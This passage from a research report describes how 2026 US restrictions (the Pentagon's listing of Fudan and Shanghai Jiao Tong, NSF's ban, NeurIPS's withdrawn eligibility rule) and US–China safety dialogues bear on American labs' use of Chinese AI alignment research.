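The Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its list of problematic foreign institutions in July 2026. The University of Pittsburgh's copy of the list, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, also includes Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), but not Peking University or the rest of Tsinghua. The Pentagon cannot fund fundamental research that American universities do with a listed institution or its equipment, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*.

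Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, links Shanghai Jiao Tong to hypersonic-weapons research in a materials laboratory. It links Fudan to a chip company that supplies the Chinese military. Neither link involves the universities' language-model groups, but the listing covers each university as a whole. The Pentagon also warned that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution could hurt a researcher's chances of getting federal funding.

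The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, announced its own ban the same month. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that NSF had previously weighed such collaborations case by case. Under the new policy, the senior researchers on an NSF project may not collaborate on it with listed institutions. They also may not hold posts at these institutions or accept research support from them during the award, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. NSF will apply the Pentagon list, among others, according to a summary by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), so the ban covers Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong.

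NSF planned to start the ban on 1 October 2026. The University of Rochester warned its staff that the ban would also affect work with former students who take jobs at listed institutions. This could break personal ties that often lead to joint papers. *Alignment for Honesty*, for example, has senior authors at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Carnegie Mellon. A similar project could not go ahead under the ban if NSF funded the American share, but an American team could still cite the paper and copy its method.

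Peking University is not on the Pentagon list, but that may not fully protect its alignment team from NSF's plan, which also covers the Commerce Department's Entity List (*NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration*, a critical article in Science and Technology Daily, 2026). The department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to that list in 2025, and Yaodong Yang holds posts at both the academy and Peking University.

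A proposed rule from the White House budget office would go further by effectively extending to every federal agency a 2011 law that keeps NASA money out of bilateral projects with China, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The newspaper, a Chinese state media outlet, cites the Washington Post. The rule was due to take effect in December 2026 after a delay. It drew nearly half a million public comments, and about 88 percent of the 50,000 the Post analysed were negative.

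Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon list changes behaviour. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that several American universities had fully dealt with the relationships it had identified with listed institutions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the US was forcing its research institutions into "taking sides" and would damage its own science, as Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026) reported. The announcement concerned formal ties, so it doesn't show whether anyone stopped using a dataset.

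### The NeurIPS reversal

In March 2026 NeurIPS adopted a rule that could have kept out many Chinese papers. It had previously refused submissions only from people and institutions on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, but its new handbook extended this to any institution under US sanctions. The China Computer Federation asked researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference, and the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for travel funding. Baptista reported for Reuters on 27 March that NeurIPS had withdrawn the change within days, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and apologised.

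NeurIPS's current rule, set out in *Institutional Eligibility*, again applies only to those on the main sanctions list and anyone affiliated with them. Caixin Global (2026) found no Chinese university on that list in late March. The withdrawn version would have affected joint work with companies more. Huawei, Hikvision and SenseTime are all on a separate Treasury list of companies with alleged military ties. Huawei had an author on Tsinghua's goal-prioritization paper, Hikvision on Fudan's second RLHF report, and SenseTime on the RePO paper.

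### Measures aimed at companies

Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to provide Claude to companies that are more than half owned by firms from China and other unsupported countries. This doesn't limit what Anthropic's researchers can read or use, but it could reduce the supply of research. The Tsinghua team needed GPT-4 to build UltraFeedback, and a Chinese team without access to the best Western models would find it harder to make a successor.

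In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale by training on their output. Training on UltraFeedback is also a form of distillation, and Hugging Face and Ai2 did it openly. The agencies did not mention that kind of academic data, but their accusations may make company lawyers more cautious about any dataset with unclear origins.

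Republican House committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar investigated American companies' use of Chinese AI. Their November 2026 report calls reliance on Chinese open-weight models a security risk and recommends keeping these models out of federal contract work. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has considered making companies disclose which Chinese models they use. Such a rule would make the use of Qwen or Kimi easier to trace, but a company that trained its own model on the BeaverTails dataset would apparently have nothing to disclose.

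### Do the restrictions explain low uptake?

The 2026 restrictions probably came too late to have caused the low uptake at American companies. Developers of the main American guard models chose their training data in 2023 and 2024. The five frontier-company papers with few references to the four universities had all appeared by January 2026, six months before the Pentagon listed Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Licences were already in place when these decisions were made, and licences and data rights are the only factors with a documented effect on reuse.

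The new rules could still discourage future reuse. A company with Pentagon contracts might avoid anything from a listed university, even where the law allows it. This effect is an assumption for now. Comparing how often American groups use work from Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong before and after July 2026, with Peking University as a control, could test it.

### Meetings between researchers

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together five times since October 2023. Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) describes them. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy themselves autonomously. A session in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Its participants included Yoshua Bengio and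 Tsinghua's Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has also held 12 rounds of talks on AI with Tsinghua's CISS since 2019, with money from private foundations. The Pentagon had put CISS on its list by June 2025, according to UC Irvine (2025), but Brookings and CISS still updated their joint glossary of AI terms in January 2026. The listing apparently did not end a project that needed no federal money.

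In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed employees, including technical staff, at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on Chinese AI safety. Maxwell, citing Politico, reports that Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said American researchers were especially interested in whether China would slow AI development if the US did, and in how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. These are policy questions. A briefing may lead someone to a Chinese paper, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has used one.

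### Testimony from visitors and researchers

The accounts below are personal testimony, and most concern companies or governments rather than university datasets. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, host Nathan Labenz describes a two-week trip in July 2026 and concludes that safety ideas have mostly flowed from West to East. One large Chinese company told Labenz that it uses an AI agent to report daily on the American safety debate. At the launch of a safety hub at Tsinghua, speakers presented American and British groups such as METR and Redwood Research as inspiration. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the event. Labenz acknowledges keeping the people and organisations anonymous, which means nobody can check the conversations. Anthropic sponsored the episode.

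*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that people who do not read Chinese sometimes assume China has no debate about AI risk. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes people in the AI industry who say they are not China experts but argue about China anyway. Language is a weaker explanation for the low uptake of methods, because the main papers from the four universities are in English.

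Li, who has worked at research institutes at Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, writes that Western researchers wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the government's. This doubt matters more for a joint policy statement than for a dataset, which anyone can inspect. There is distrust in China too. Labenz heard that some people there regard AI safety as a Western plot to slow the country down, but did not meet anyone who seemed to believe it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, who wants cheap, open AI for everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

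Private donors paid for much of the early Western safety field, and Labenz found no comparable nonprofit sector in China. Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. EconoTimes reports that a foreign nonprofit has to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and that money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. The lack of funding helps explain why China has few independent safety institutes for Western groups to work with, but not why a Western lab would overlook a free dataset from Peking University.

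Visitors to a Shanghai conference in July 2026 came away with different impressions of how China approaches AI safety. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules, and that regulators care most about controlling information. Several Chinese contacts told him that US limits on computer chips make safety worse, because companies with too few chips cut back on testing. In the same collection, Paul Triolo saw a maturing network of safety institutions and thought it should now be taken seriously in Western debate. Labenz's account suggests that university researchers share many technical interests with Western groups but are more conventional. One professor who has published widely on AI safety was surprised to hear that over lunch Americans compare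 their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.
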